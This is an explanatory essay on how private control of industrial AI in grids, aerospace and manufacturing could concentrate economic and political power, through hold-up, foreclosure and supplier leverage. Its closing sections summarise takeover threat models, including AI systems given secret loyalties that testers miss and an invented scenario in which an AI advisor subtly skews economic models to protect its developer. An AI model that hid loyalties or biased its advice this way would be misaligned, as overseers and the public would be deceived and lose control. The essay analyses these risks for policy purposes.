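# Concentration of power through private control of AI in critical infrastructure, aerospace and manufacturing

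## What it means for private firms to control industrial AI

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used to design, manufacture or operate physical things such as engines, factories, satellites and power grids. Private companies supply much of it, including to operators of *critical infrastructure*, the power, water, transport and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm a country. This has raised concern about *concentration of power*, in which a few people, facing weak checks, can make decisions that bind many others. If a grid operator, an airline and a carmaker all came to rely on software from the same few companies, the owners of those companies might be able to dictate terms to them, and perhaps to rivals and governments as well.

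### What the technology does and who sells it

PJM Interconnection coordinates the high-voltage grid that serves 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its application round for connecting new power plants to that grid, which closed in April 2026, drew 811 proposals. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) mentions HyperQ, a tool from Google's grid project Tapestry, as one of the aids its staff use to process the paperwork. HyperQ finds sections of the documents that need a closer look and helps to assess them, according to an earlier release from PJM (2026). It may affect how soon new plants get permission to connect, which PJM is still evaluating, but it does not open circuit breakers or dispatch power plants.

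Technicians inspect the turbine blades inside an aircraft engine with a borescope, a camera on a thin probe, then check the images for damage. GE Aerospace (2025) has begun to give its repair shops, and customers who service the LEAP engine for narrowbody airliners, a tool that guides technicians to the images worth reviewing. The company says the tool halves inspection time. GE Aerospace's *AI in Action* lists other uses, including preliminary engine design and the inspection of new parts with a model that the company trained on 30 years of part data. The company says human experts make the final decisions.

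Factory machines run on code in programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers that start motors and open valves. In April 2026 the German engineering group Siemens (2026) began selling an AI agent that writes this code, configures the devices and revises its work until the result meets preset benchmarks. Siemens had piloted the agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. By the company's own figures, it works two to five times as fast as engineers do by hand.

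Four kinds of company sell such systems. *Frontier AI developers* train some of the most capable models in existence, and some now adapt them for industry. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots running a Google model handled and packed car parts with a 96 percent success rate, according to Fakti's *How Google’s Humanoid Robots Started Working at the Mercedes Factory*. *Specialist start-ups* work on physical tasks from the outset. For ten months, a Figure AI robot positioned sheet metal for welding at a BMW Group plant in the US. Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos leads, wants to build an "artificial general engineer", according to Hoffman's (2026) *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*.

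Cloud companies rent out *compute*, the chips and data centres that AI models need for training and running, and increasingly offer AI tools as well. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes how a US national laboratory and Amazon's cloud arm are testing AI that could help control-room operators plan power shutoffs during wildfires. Established engineering-software firms have customers who already use their products in their daily work. Siemens, for example, can offer its new agent to the more than 600,000 users of its existing automation platform.

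The types of company that control industrial AI overlap. Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer, and Siemens is testing AI applications in live production at its Erlangen factory with the chipmaker Nvidia. A good model is also only part of the product. *Rethinking industrial artificial intelligence* (2025) criticises current approaches for overemphasising algorithms and proposes a framework that gives equal standing to domain knowledge and high-quality data. If that is right, the company with the best general-purpose model still lacks the knowledge and data that GE Aerospace or Siemens has spent decades collecting, and the power to build industrial AI is more dispersed than a ranking of models would suggest.

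### Concentration, market power, leverage and political power

Discussions of AI companies often conflate four conditions that can exist separately. A hypothetical market for blade-inspection software illustrates the differences.

Suppose two companies each have half the market for this software. That market is *concentrated*. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of the squared market shares in percent, and it runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Here it is 50² + 50² = 5,000. But if a repair shop can switch between the two products in an afternoon, each seller has to match the other's price, and neither can charge much above cost.

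*Market power* is the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Economists often gauge it with the Lerner index, (P − MC)/P, where P is the price and MC the cost of supplying one more unit. A price of 100 and a marginal cost of 80 give 0.2. (Software costs almost nothing to copy, so its index runs high even when the seller has barely recovered the cost of development. A fat margin on an AI product is weak evidence by itself.)

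Economists have long disputed how far concentration signals market power. *Some Observations on Claims That Rising Market Power Is Responsible for U.S. Economy Ills* (Carlton, 2020) repeats Harold Demsetz's 1973 argument that competition can raise concentration by letting efficient firms grow. In the US evidence that Carlton reviews, concentration and productivity rose together. Margins also rose, while prices did not, but the productivity gains do not seem to have reached buyers as lower prices. The evidence therefore does not fully support either side.

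If one of the two inspection products became so much better that its maker could double the price and keep its customers, the maker would have market power. It would still have little *leverage*, which is the ability to change what others do by threatening to withhold something they need. A shop that lost access would go back to looking through every picture, and inspections would take twice as long. Shops would pay to avoid this delay, but no airline would change its fleet plans or hand over its maintenance records because of it.

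An AI supplier gains leverage when its customers can no longer return to their earlier methods. Suppose that aircraft maintenance shops have let their experienced inspectors go and that insurers accept only the inspection software's reports. The software is then a *chokepoint*, a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot avoid, and its maker can ask for things other than money. The maker still has little political power, because an airline can sue over a broken contract, the aviation regulator can approve a substitute, and a legislature can order the company to keep supplying. Political power would be concentrated only if those institutions could not act, or would not because they also needed the supplier.

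A vendor can have leverage over its customers even in a market with many suppliers. A plant that has built its production line around one vendor among twenty may find that vendor as hard to leave as a monopolist. The vendor's leverage depends on the *switching cost*, which is what the customer loses in money, time and output by changing supplier.

Some kinds of power also involve no threat. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical forms. A tool that directs a reviewer's attention to some pages of an application and away from others has a little epistemic power, meaning power over what people come to know, even if its owner never asks for anything. *The Digital Gorilla* also treats certain advanced AI systems as societal actors alongside people, states and enterprises. That framing has a drawback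 for studying who controls industrial AI, because it draws attention away from the shareholders and executives who decide what the systems are for.

### The chain that the concern needs

The worry about private industrial AI joins these conditions into a sequence:

1. A few firms hold a capability that others cannot readily reproduce.
2. Customers come to depend on it.
3. Their dependence gives the firms' owners leverage.
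4. The checks on how the owners use that leverage are weak.

Private control of industrial AI concentrates power only when few firms have a capability, others depend on it, and regulation is too weak to limit the leverage this gives those firms. A firm gains no leverage from a rare capability that nobody depends on. An ordinary water company has strong leverage over its customers, but strong regulation limits how it can use it.

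*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme scenario that begins with a possible *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research, which could leave one developer far ahead. Large undertakings have always required the cooperation of many people; the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. An owner with a large enough AI workforce would no longer need that cooperation, which would weaken the checks that rest on people's ability to withhold their labour. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to this outcome quite speculative and lists reasons why power might stay distributed, for example that AI research may not accelerate itself strongly or that existing regulation may be sufficient. It also notes that no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Doubts about this scenario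 do not settle the more modest industrial concern, because a supplier could have harmful leverage over a grid operator without an intelligence explosion.

The kind of evidence differs for each link. Scarce capability can be measured by market shares, ownership of chips, and the gap between the best models and the next best. These measurements describe the present well, but they do not show whether a newcomer could enter if prices rose. They can also leave out substitutes, especially *open-weight models*, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them.

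Industrial trials and adoption figures are less direct evidence of dependence than they seem. A trial can establish that a tool works in one plant, usually according to the company that sells it. The 600,000 people who can buy the Siemens agent are only potential users, and the figure doesn't measure how many factories would stop if the agent became unavailable. Outages are more informative because they show what actually stops. But most are accidents that last hours or days, and a customer who can't operate during one may still be able to change supplier within a year.

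The claim that dependence on a supplier gives it leverage rests on economic theory and recorded cases. The theory describes the conditions under which a threat is credible and profitable, but not how often those conditions occur. The cases show that suppliers sometimes make such threats, but they are a skewed sample because public disputes between companies and governments are widely reported, while customers who give in quietly leave no record.

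The evidence is weakest on what can check these firms' power. Historians can show what governments did about earlier monopolies, but this is useful only if AI resembles railways or telephones closely enough. Political threat models trace step by step how someone might seize or erode power, which can show that a path is coherent but not how likely it is. Expert surveys record what informed people believe. Mundane facts about record-keeping can matter as much. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports a single expert's judgement that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that judgement is accurate, a regulator who wanted to audit a supplier's tool after a failure would often lack the records to do so.

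### Kinds of private control

"Private" can describe any company that a state does not own, including Siemens and GE Aerospace, whose shares anyone can buy. More narrowly, it describes a company whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Such a company raises money from chosen investors, who may negotiate board seats and access to the accounts, while outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them. Prometheus raised $12 billion this way, and Hoffman found that its leaders declined to name the manufacturers whose test results feed its models.

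Listing a company does not by itself disperse control, because shares can carry unequal votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and other shareholders hold the remaining 90, with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 percent. Other shareholders can sell their shares and, in most countries, sue, but they cannot outvote the founder in board elections. When one person's control extends across several industries, as Elon Musk's does at the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, the board is a weak check on how that person uses any leverage the company has.

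A firm's power also depends on what it owns. The owner of a *model* decides who may use it, at what price and for which purposes, as long as the trained parameters stay secret. The owner of the *compute* can refuse to run any model, whoever owns it. The owner of the *plant* decides what to make and whom to employ, and usually holds the operating data that could be used to train the next model.

An AI model and the computing infrastructure it runs on often belong to different parties. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States is building GridSearch, a system to look for places where large new loads such as data centres could connect to the power grid at low cost. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that the underlying model came from an open-source project whose contributors included IBM Research and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, while Amazon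 provides cloud infrastructure for further development. Amazon could withdraw its infrastructure but not the model, so Brookhaven would face the cost and delay of moving elsewhere. This puts Amazon in a much weaker position than if it owned both.

AI developers and cloud companies depend on each other. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes their partnerships as moving from exclusive deals, such as the early one between Microsoft and OpenAI, towards mutual dependence. It also argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep an advantage over smaller cloud firms through their access to data, talent and routes to customers.

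Economists call one firm's ownership of several successive steps of production *vertical integration*. A company with both a leading model and the factories that use it might practice *foreclosure* by supplying its own factories first, denying the model to competing manufacturers, or offering them worse terms. A supplier with no factories has less reason to do this, since every manufacturer is a potential customer. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), for example, promises industrial engineers full control over their own data and production environments, and the French developer counts the aircraft maker Airbus among its partners.

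Some arrangements fall between owning a factory and only supplying it with AI. In May 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic announced a services firm with roughly $1.5 billion in backing from Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other asset managers. According to Forrester's *What Anthropic’s Two Recent Announcements Mean For Manufacturers*, the firm will place engineers inside client companies, starting with those its private-equity investors already own, many of them manufacturers. Anthropic does not own these factories, but the people who decide which AI they adopt have money in the firm that installs it, so competing suppliers may find it harder to win their business.

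### Industrial policy, public and private

An investor who buys factories and decides which of them get the best AI is doing something people normally associate with governments. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, define *industrial policy* as government policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for a public goal, such as growth, security of supply, good jobs or a cleaner energy system. In a column for the Japanese research institute RIETI, they stress that such policy is intentional and selective, favouring some activities over others. A tax cut for all companies would not count, even if steelmakers gained most from it. Subsidies are the most obvious tool, but governments can also offer import protection, exemptions from particular rules, public training or land, or set up a council where officials and companies sort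 out what is holding an industry back. They usually attach conditions to the help.

One argument for industrial policy is that governments can solve coordination problems. Suppose a battery plant is profitable only if someone nearby makes electrodes, and an electrode plant is profitable only if someone nearby makes batteries. Each investor waits for the other, and neither plant gets built. Juhász and colleagues note that a government may not need to spend anything to solve this, since it can get the investors to commit at the same time. A private owner with enough capital to build both plants could also solve it, without needing anyone else's agreement.

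A *quasi-industrial-policy actor* is a private firm whose investment decisions shape a country's industries as a government's industrial policy would. The term includes "quasi" because the economists' definition of industrial policy covers only governments. A firm can be as selective and deliberate as a ministry, and it can attach conditions to the use of its model as a ministry does to a grant. But it cannot levy taxes or impose tariffs, and it has no duty to pursue a public goal, though it may profess one. A firm that sells the same software on the same terms to every manufacturer does not qualify, even if it is large and changes the economy a great deal, because it does not choose which industries the country will have.

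Governments are also active in this market. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) finds that the US administration is reducing the financial risk of building data centres, opening foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and taking shares in important companies along the AI supply chain. According to a commentary on the website of the Economic Security Project, a US advocacy group, such entanglement is to be expected in any industry with huge capital needs and few sellers, such as railways, aerospace and banking. The AI Now Institute reports a growing number of hybrid arrangements that pool public and private resources and don't fit a strict division between state and market. A company in which the government holds shares can therefore be an instrument of public industrial policy while also making something like industrial policy of its own through the plants it chooses to build or buy.

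## How a supplier of AI gains leverage over its customers

### Why few firms may end up supplying AI

A developer pays most of the cost of an AI model before it has any customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish the large fixed cost of training a general model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each use, and the low cost of running it. With a fixed cost F, a cost c of serving each customer and n customers, the average cost per customer is F/n + c. If F is $1 billion and c is $10,000, a developer with 1,000 customers has to recover $1.01 million from each, while one with 10,000 customers needs only $110,000 and can use these *economies of scale* to undercut the smaller firm. Developers also benefit from *economies of scope*, because one model can help design turbines and plan power grids, and each new industry spreads the training cost further.

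The research group Epoch put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model, at $130 million. By then, spending on compute for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. When the cost of a leading model grows faster than the market, the market has room for fewer developers. In the extreme case it becomes a *natural monopoly*, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra leave open which effect will be stronger.

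A new AI company needs chips and skilled engineers as well as money. A few companies dominate the chip industry, and engineers take years to learn how to train a frontier model. Those who can do it prefer to work where the compute is, so a new company usually has to pay them a premium to leave an established one.

Customers may add to the leading supplier's advantage by generating data that improve its model, which then attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that competition can survive while models learn mainly from fixed public datasets, but that the industry tips towards natural monopoly once this feedback loop exceeds a critical strength. Korinek and Vipra give the loop less weight, noting that user data are not the main source of better models. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that a lagging firm can benefit more from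 extra data than the leader if the returns to data fall quickly enough. Manufacturers hold much of the useful industrial data, so the supplier's advantage also depends heavily on whether their contracts let it reuse those data.

The market had not tipped towards one or a few dominant suppliers when Korinek and Vipra wrote. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. This is good evidence that a lead can vanish quickly, but weaker evidence that competition will last. Many digital platforms also competed at a loss for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors, and investors backed them partly in the hope of owning a survivor.

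### Hold-up

A high switching cost exposes a customer to *hold-up*, even in a market with many suppliers. Hold-up happens when a company makes an investment that is worth much less with any other partner, and its current partner then demands better terms.

A hypothetical aircraft parts maker with yearly costs of $450 million pays $4.5 million a year for an AI design service, about what rival services charge. Over several years, it rebuilds its drawings, test procedures and staff training around the service, until switching suppliers would cost it $20 million in delayed orders and repeated tests. At renewal, the supplier can charge nearly $20 million more than its rivals over the life of the new contract, and the parts maker is still better off staying. If switching would cost only $2 million, the supplier could charge nearly $2 million more.

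These sums are upper limits, which the supplier reaches only if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The supplier also risks losing a customer who pays $4.5 million a year and costs little to serve. Two equally strong bargainers might split the $20 million. Instead of money, the supplier could ask for the parts maker's test data or a promise to buy nothing from a competitor, as long as the parts maker would lose less by agreeing than by leaving.

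*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models hold-up by a supplier that also competes with its customers. In the first period, the supplier gives everyone equally good service so that customers build their products on it. In the second, it worsens those customers' service, through slower responses or tighter limits, until their profit falls to what they could earn with another supplier minus the cost of switching. It can do this without changing its list price. Customers who foresee this may never sign up, and both sides then lose a worthwhile deal. A supplier can therefore have good reason to commit in advance not to degrade its service.

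A supplier also has to limit its fee because customers might give up AI altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which can charge each firm for access and for every unit of use. If there is no access fee, firms will accept a usage fee of up to the cost of making a unit without AI minus the labour cost of making it with AI. For a part that costs $100 to make without AI and $70 in labour with it, the maximum is $30. The monopolist typically charges the maximum, and if a regulator caps one of the two fees, the monopolist raises the other.

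This ceiling rises once a manufacturer has lost its old skills. If returning to the old method would now cost $120 a part, the supplier can charge $50. Athey and Scott Morton warn that whole countries could lose capability in the same way and would bargain from a weaker position once their own producers had gone. But in their model, AI also lowers the wages of the workers it displaces, which makes the old method cheaper and lowers the ceiling.

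### Why a cheap input can stop production

The parts maker spends only 1 percent of its budget on the design service, so the supplier has little leverage over it through price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result from cost theory to show why.

Write C for the cost of making one unit of a product, p for the price of an input and x for the amount of that input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px/C. If the price rises by a small amount dp while the firm goes on buying the same quantity, C rises by x·dp. Dividing by C gives

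dC/C = (px/C) × (dp/p) = θ × (dp/p).

The percentage rise in the product's cost is the percentage rise in the input's price times the input's share of cost, θ. The firm could use less of the input, but after a small price change this saves almost nothing, because the firm was already using the cheapest mix of inputs. The design fee is 1 percent of the parts maker's costs (θ = 0.01), so doubling the fee raises those costs by 1 percent, from $450 million to $454.5 million. Even the full $20 million of hold-up, spread over a five-year contract, adds less than 1 percent to annual costs.

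The formula assumes that the firm can still buy x. If it can't, and x has no substitute, the firm can't produce anything, however much it would pay for x. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from China. China began to require export licences for it in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu also cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers suffered large losses too, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

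How closely AI resembles gallium depends on what the AI does. A factory can keep making existing parts if it loses a design tool, but it may stop the same day if it loses the software that runs its machines. The parts maker's costs are about $8.7 million a week. If half of those costs continue during a shutdown, each idle week costs it more than $4 million, close to the annual fee for the AI. AI leaves a manufacturer more exposed than gallium does in one respect, because the manufacturer can store a year's supply of gallium but cannot stockpile a service that runs in someone else's data centre.

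The small fee also makes the threat cheaper to carry out. If the supplier cuts off the parts maker, it loses $4.5 million a year in fees but can cause about that much damage every week. The reaction of its other customers should restrain it. If it has 1,000 others of the same size and the cut-off scares away one in a hundred, it loses another $45 million a year. A supplier with few competitors faces less of this risk, because its customers would struggle to replace it.

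### When joint ownership lowers prices

Joint ownership removes the hold-up problem between the supplier and the manufacturer, because neither gains by forcing worse terms on the other. It can also make the product cheaper. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of separate monopolies produces less and charges more than a single integrated firm, because each monopoly adds its own markup. Economists call this *double marginalisation*.

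Suppose one AI supplier serves one manufacturer, whose customers buy 100 − P units when the price is P dollars. Each unit needs AI services that cost the supplier $20 to provide, and the manufacturer has no other costs. The supplier earns the most by charging the manufacturer $60 a unit. The manufacturer adds its own markup and sells 20 units at $80, which earns the supplier $800 and the manufacturer $400. A single owner of both firms would sell 40 units at $60 and make $1,600, so buyers would pay less and the owner would earn more than the two firms combined.

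The supplier could get the same result without a merger by charging $20 a unit, its own cost, and collecting its profit through a fixed fee. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, though, fixed fees reduce the number of manufacturers that can afford to enter the market, which leaves buyers with less variety.

Integration also has a drawback for the merged firm. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a separate developer and user of AI with a merged pair. The merged pair has no licence fee between them, so the user puts more effort into adapting the model and carries that experience into the next period. But if the merged firm has to use its own model, it can't switch when a newcomer offers one that is cheaper to adapt. This restriction matters a good deal because leads in the industry have lasted about a year.

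### When the supplier competes with its customers

If the AI supplier buys a factory that competes with the parts maker, it can still earn more by selling the parts maker its best model than by withholding it. Withholding the model would move $50 million of yearly sales from the parts maker to the supplier's factory. The factory would make a profit of $5 million on those sales, slightly more than the present fee of $4.5 million. But if the parts maker is more efficient and would make $8 million on the same sales before paying for the AI, it would accept a fee of $7 million to keep them, which is $2 million more than the factory would earn.

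The Chicago School, a group of antitrust scholars that included Robert Bork and Richard Posner, argued that a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit, which the owner of the essential input can collect through the input's price. On this view, the owner would lose money by excluding an efficient rival, because that rival is a good customer.

Rey and Tirole (2006) reply in *A Primer on Foreclosure* that the supplier often can't collect this profit because it can't make a believable promise not to sell to a buyer's competitors. In their example, a patent holder sells a licence to one company and is then tempted to sell licences to that company's competitors. The first company expects this, so it offers little for its licence.

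The market from the last example illustrates their argument, this time with two competing manufacturers. The supplier would like each to make 20 units, sell them at $60 and pay it $1,200, which would leave it $1,600 after costs. But once the second manufacturer has signed, the supplier and the first can gain by secretly raising the first one's order to 30 units. The market price then falls to $50, and the second manufacturer has paid $1,200 for goods that bring in $1,000. Since both manufacturers expect such deals, neither will pay $1,200. In the outcome that Rey and Tirole consider most plausible, each makes about 27 units, the price is about $47 and the supplier earns about $1,420. The supplier can restore the $60 price and its $1,600 profit by buying one manufacturer and refusing to supply the other.

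A merger raises the price from $47 to $60 in this example, whereas it cut the price from $80 to $60 in the earlier one. The results differ because this example has competing manufacturers and a supplier that sells whole orders for a lump sum, which leaves no second markup for a merger to remove. A regulator predicting the effect of an AI developer buying a factory would therefore need to know how many competitors the factory has and how the developer charges for its model.

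Foreclosure is also less attractive when the excluded firm can turn to a slightly worse substitute. The supplier then loses a fee without removing the competitor, and Rey and Tirole find that an integrated supplier will generally sell such firms a limited amount. Customers may also leave before the supplier excludes them. When AT&T separated from its equipment-making arm in 1995, the regional telephone companies that bought much of the equipment were about to become its competitors. They had reason to fear that AT&T would favour its own telephone business, and might have switched to other manufacturers. An AI developer that acquires factories gives every competing manufacturer the same reason for concern, and it may lose more in AI sales than it gains from the factories.

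Between full access and refusal lies a range of worse service, which is where Besanson expects most of the trouble. In his model the supplier gives its own product better service than its rivals get if

α·m·s₀·(1 − s₀ + s) > p·ρ·η/q.

The left side is the gain from taking customers away from rivals. It depends on the share of product quality that comes from AI (α), the supplier's profit margin on its own product (m), that product's market share (s₀) and each rival's market share (s). The right side is the loss of access fees. It depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival signs up (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to quality (η) and the quality rivals receive (q). With invented values of α = 0.5, m = 0.4, s₀ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the left side is 0.054. With p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the right side is 0.047, so the supplier discriminates. If rivals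 can leave more easily, so that η is 0.8, the right side rises to 0.075 and the supplier treats them equally.

Besanson applies the model to real developers but sets several inputs by judgement, so the results indicate little more than relative risk. Anthropic earned about 80 percent of its revenue from business customers and access fees in early 2026, so it had little reason to degrade that service to benefit its consumer chatbot. The incentive was stronger in programming tools, where Anthropic's own product competes with products built on its models. Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured its own tool, which is some reassurance. However, nobody had systematically measured service quality across customers, and a competitor would find it hard to tell deliberately slowed service from an ordinary shortage of computing capacity.

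A developer can also sell one model to everyone and keep a better one for selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.7 generally but restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger in cybersecurity, to about 12 partners. In Besanson's model, the gain from this arrangement grows with the gap between the two AI models and with the fraction of customers shut out. He accepts that restricting a dangerous capability can benefit society, so the restriction alone doesn't reveal the developer's motive. His claim that ordinary competition won't erode the advantage holds only while no other developer releases an equally good model.

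### The argument that AI favours large pools of capital

AI could also enrich those who already own a great deal without giving them leverage over a particular customer. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy. Competition therefore pushes its price towards zero, and profiting from it requires some other advantage. In the past that could be expertise, because few people could extract a valuable insight from a mass of published research. If AI lets everyone do so, the capital to act on the insight becomes the scarce resource. Many firms may learn of a better alloy at the same time, but only those that can pay for a foundry will make it. A company that pools capital to buy factories, as Prometheus plans to do, would be well placed to profit.

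Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that economists have not settled whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns, but they think AI will give larger pools that advantage. Investors would then have reason to merge their funds and hand decisions to a few people or AI systems, whose higher returns would attract still more money. They call the extreme case, in which one or very few actors hold most financial and market power, a "capital singularity".

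Their paper is a position paper with no formal model or data on returns, and its argument has gaps. A small firm with a good plan can borrow, so scarce capital favours the rich only to the extent that lenders can't recognise good plans, and AI might help lenders recognise them. AI could also reduce the money a project needs, for instance by replacing physical prototypes with simulations. The argument concerns public information, but much of what makes a factory productive is private, and Vincent and colleagues expect firms to become more secretive. They propose that producers of information bargain collectively over its use, which manufacturers with decades of test records could also do if antitrust law allowed it.

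### Open-weight models, competing suppliers and supply contracts

An open-weight model limits what a closed supplier can charge. Suppose the parts maker could run an open model for $3 million a year, and the closed service produces designs worth $1.5 million a year more. The closed supplier can then charge $4.5 million a year, plus whatever the switching cost allows. If open models improve until the closed service's advantage is worth only $0.5 million, the $4.5 million falls to $3.5 million. Customers do use open models. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But OpenRouter's users are set up to switch models, unlike a factory with a certified production process.

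Open weights protect a customer better against being cut off than against high prices, because nobody can withdraw a copy of the model that the customer has already downloaded. The customer still needs chips to run the model, staff to adapt it, and someone to keep publishing new versions. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and lost little by doing so. A company can reverse such a policy when its interests change. Vincent and colleagues add that open models won't spread power much if the best closed models stay ahead, or if profiting from an open model takes capital that few people have.

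Competition among suppliers is strongest before the customer signs. Each bidder knows that it will be able to charge more later, so bidders may offer low introductory prices that give the customer some of that future profit in advance. After signing, how much the customer benefits from competition depends on how easily it can still switch. Besanson notes that software which routes requests among several models lowers the cost of switching and weakens the supplier's incentive to discriminate. A manufacturer can also keep a second service tested and ready. If that costs the parts maker $1 million a year and cuts its loss from switching from $20 million to $2 million, it spends $5 million over a five-year contract to reduce what the supplier can extract by $18 million.

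Microsoft's control of Windows and Office would let it steer users towards the models of OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily. Encouragingly, by March 2026 it was also offering Anthropic's models in its Copilot assistant, which Besanson attributes to competition and regulatory scrutiny. But Microsoft had also invested in Anthropic, so its choice is weaker evidence of how it would treat a developer in which it had no stake.

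A long contract can fix the fee and oblige the supplier to keep the service running. This works well against simple hold-up over price, as long as the contract outlasts the customer's investment. It works less well for quality, which has many dimensions that the parties must define and measure. Damages are also a poor substitute for supply if the contract caps them at a year's fees and an idle factory loses that much in about a week. A customer with enough bargaining power could require the supplier to deposit a working copy of the model with a third party, which would release it if service stopped. This would give the customer much of the security of an open-weight model.

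Promises of equal treatment can raise prices. In the example with two manufacturers, the supplier's secret deals bring the price down to $47. Rey and Tirole show that a rule requiring the same terms for everyone can prevent such deals and so help the supplier keep the monopoly price of $60. Equal terms protect a manufacturer from a supplier that favours its own factory, but buyers of the final product may pay more as a result.

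Access to future models is the hardest thing for a customer to secure by contract. A promise to supply today's model for five years loses value as better ones appear, and a promise to supply "the best available model" lets the supplier decide when a new one is ready for customers. If the supplier also owns a factory that competes with a customer, such as a parts maker, it can comply with every clause and still let that factory use each new model six months before the customer does.

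## How economic control could become political power

An AI supplier's leverage over its customers becomes political power only if the supplier can sway or bypass the institutions that could restrain it, such as courts and regulators. Akimitsu recounts how the economist Luigi Zingales described in 2017 how this might happen. Market power gives a company both the means and the motive to seek political influence, which can then protect its market power.

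This loop can start in any industry. Writers on AI risk add that it has always been limited because owners and rulers need other people to work, fight and administer for them, and that AI might remove that need.

### Three routes that reinforce one another

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, describes three routes to it. In a *power grab*, a group uses AI to take control of an existing institution, such as a government. Through *economic forces*, a group becomes rich enough to sway such institutions or do without them. *Epistemic interference* erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest.

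Anyone who controls a government or a leading company can more easily gather wealth and steer information. Wealth buys political influence, which can help someone prepare a power grab. People who can't tell what is going on are unlikely to stop someone from amassing wealth or seizing power. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which of these routes to concentrated power matters most. Steering information (epistemic interference) is the least studied, and Hadshar doubts that it would be enough by itself.

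The profile includes an invented scenario in which a company called Apex AI supplies security systems, data analysis and AI advice to the council that oversees American AI development. The president proposes to block a merger that would leave Apex and a competitor with 60 percent of the compute behind US AI systems. The council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. Those models subtly favour Apex, but less advanced AI can't detect the bias. The scenario depends on this gap in ability, because a president with access to a nearly equal model from another company could use it to check the prediction. A grid regulator that used a developer's model to assess the same developer's plans for a data centre would face a smaller version of this problem, and it could also protect itself by checking the results with another company's model.

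### Coups and the state's choice of suppliers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation even dictators need. (Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.)

The paper identifies three risk factors. Leaders could deploy an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone at an AI developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's in areas such as strategy and persuasion. All three risks assume much more capable AI than existed when the paper appeared in April 2025. The first two also assume that governments or armies have given such systems important work.

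Mature democracies almost never suffer coups, as 80,000 Hours points out, which is somewhat reassuring. But every state in that record needed human soldiers and officials, so the record is a poor guide to a state that doesn't need them. The main question is whether democracies would automate these jobs without building in checks as strong as a soldier's ability to disobey. Forethought expects armies to automate carefully but fears that military rivalry would rush them.

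Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A secret loyalty in one product would then compromise only part of the state's systems, and the other products could help to expose it. The policy also makes it easier to switch providers, which weakens each provider's bargaining position. The providers must be truly independent, however, because two that adapt the same model could both pass on its hidden flaws.

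### Rules that developers give their models

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Forethought wants these to forbid any help with a coup. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models prohibits them from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec also sets boundaries for its models, and OpenAI decides what those boundaries are.

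These rules constrain customers more than owners. A customer can't retrain a closed model, whereas the owner can rewrite the document, train a version without the rules or keep an unrestricted model for its own use. Anthropic's constitution covers only the models it offers for general access. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power.

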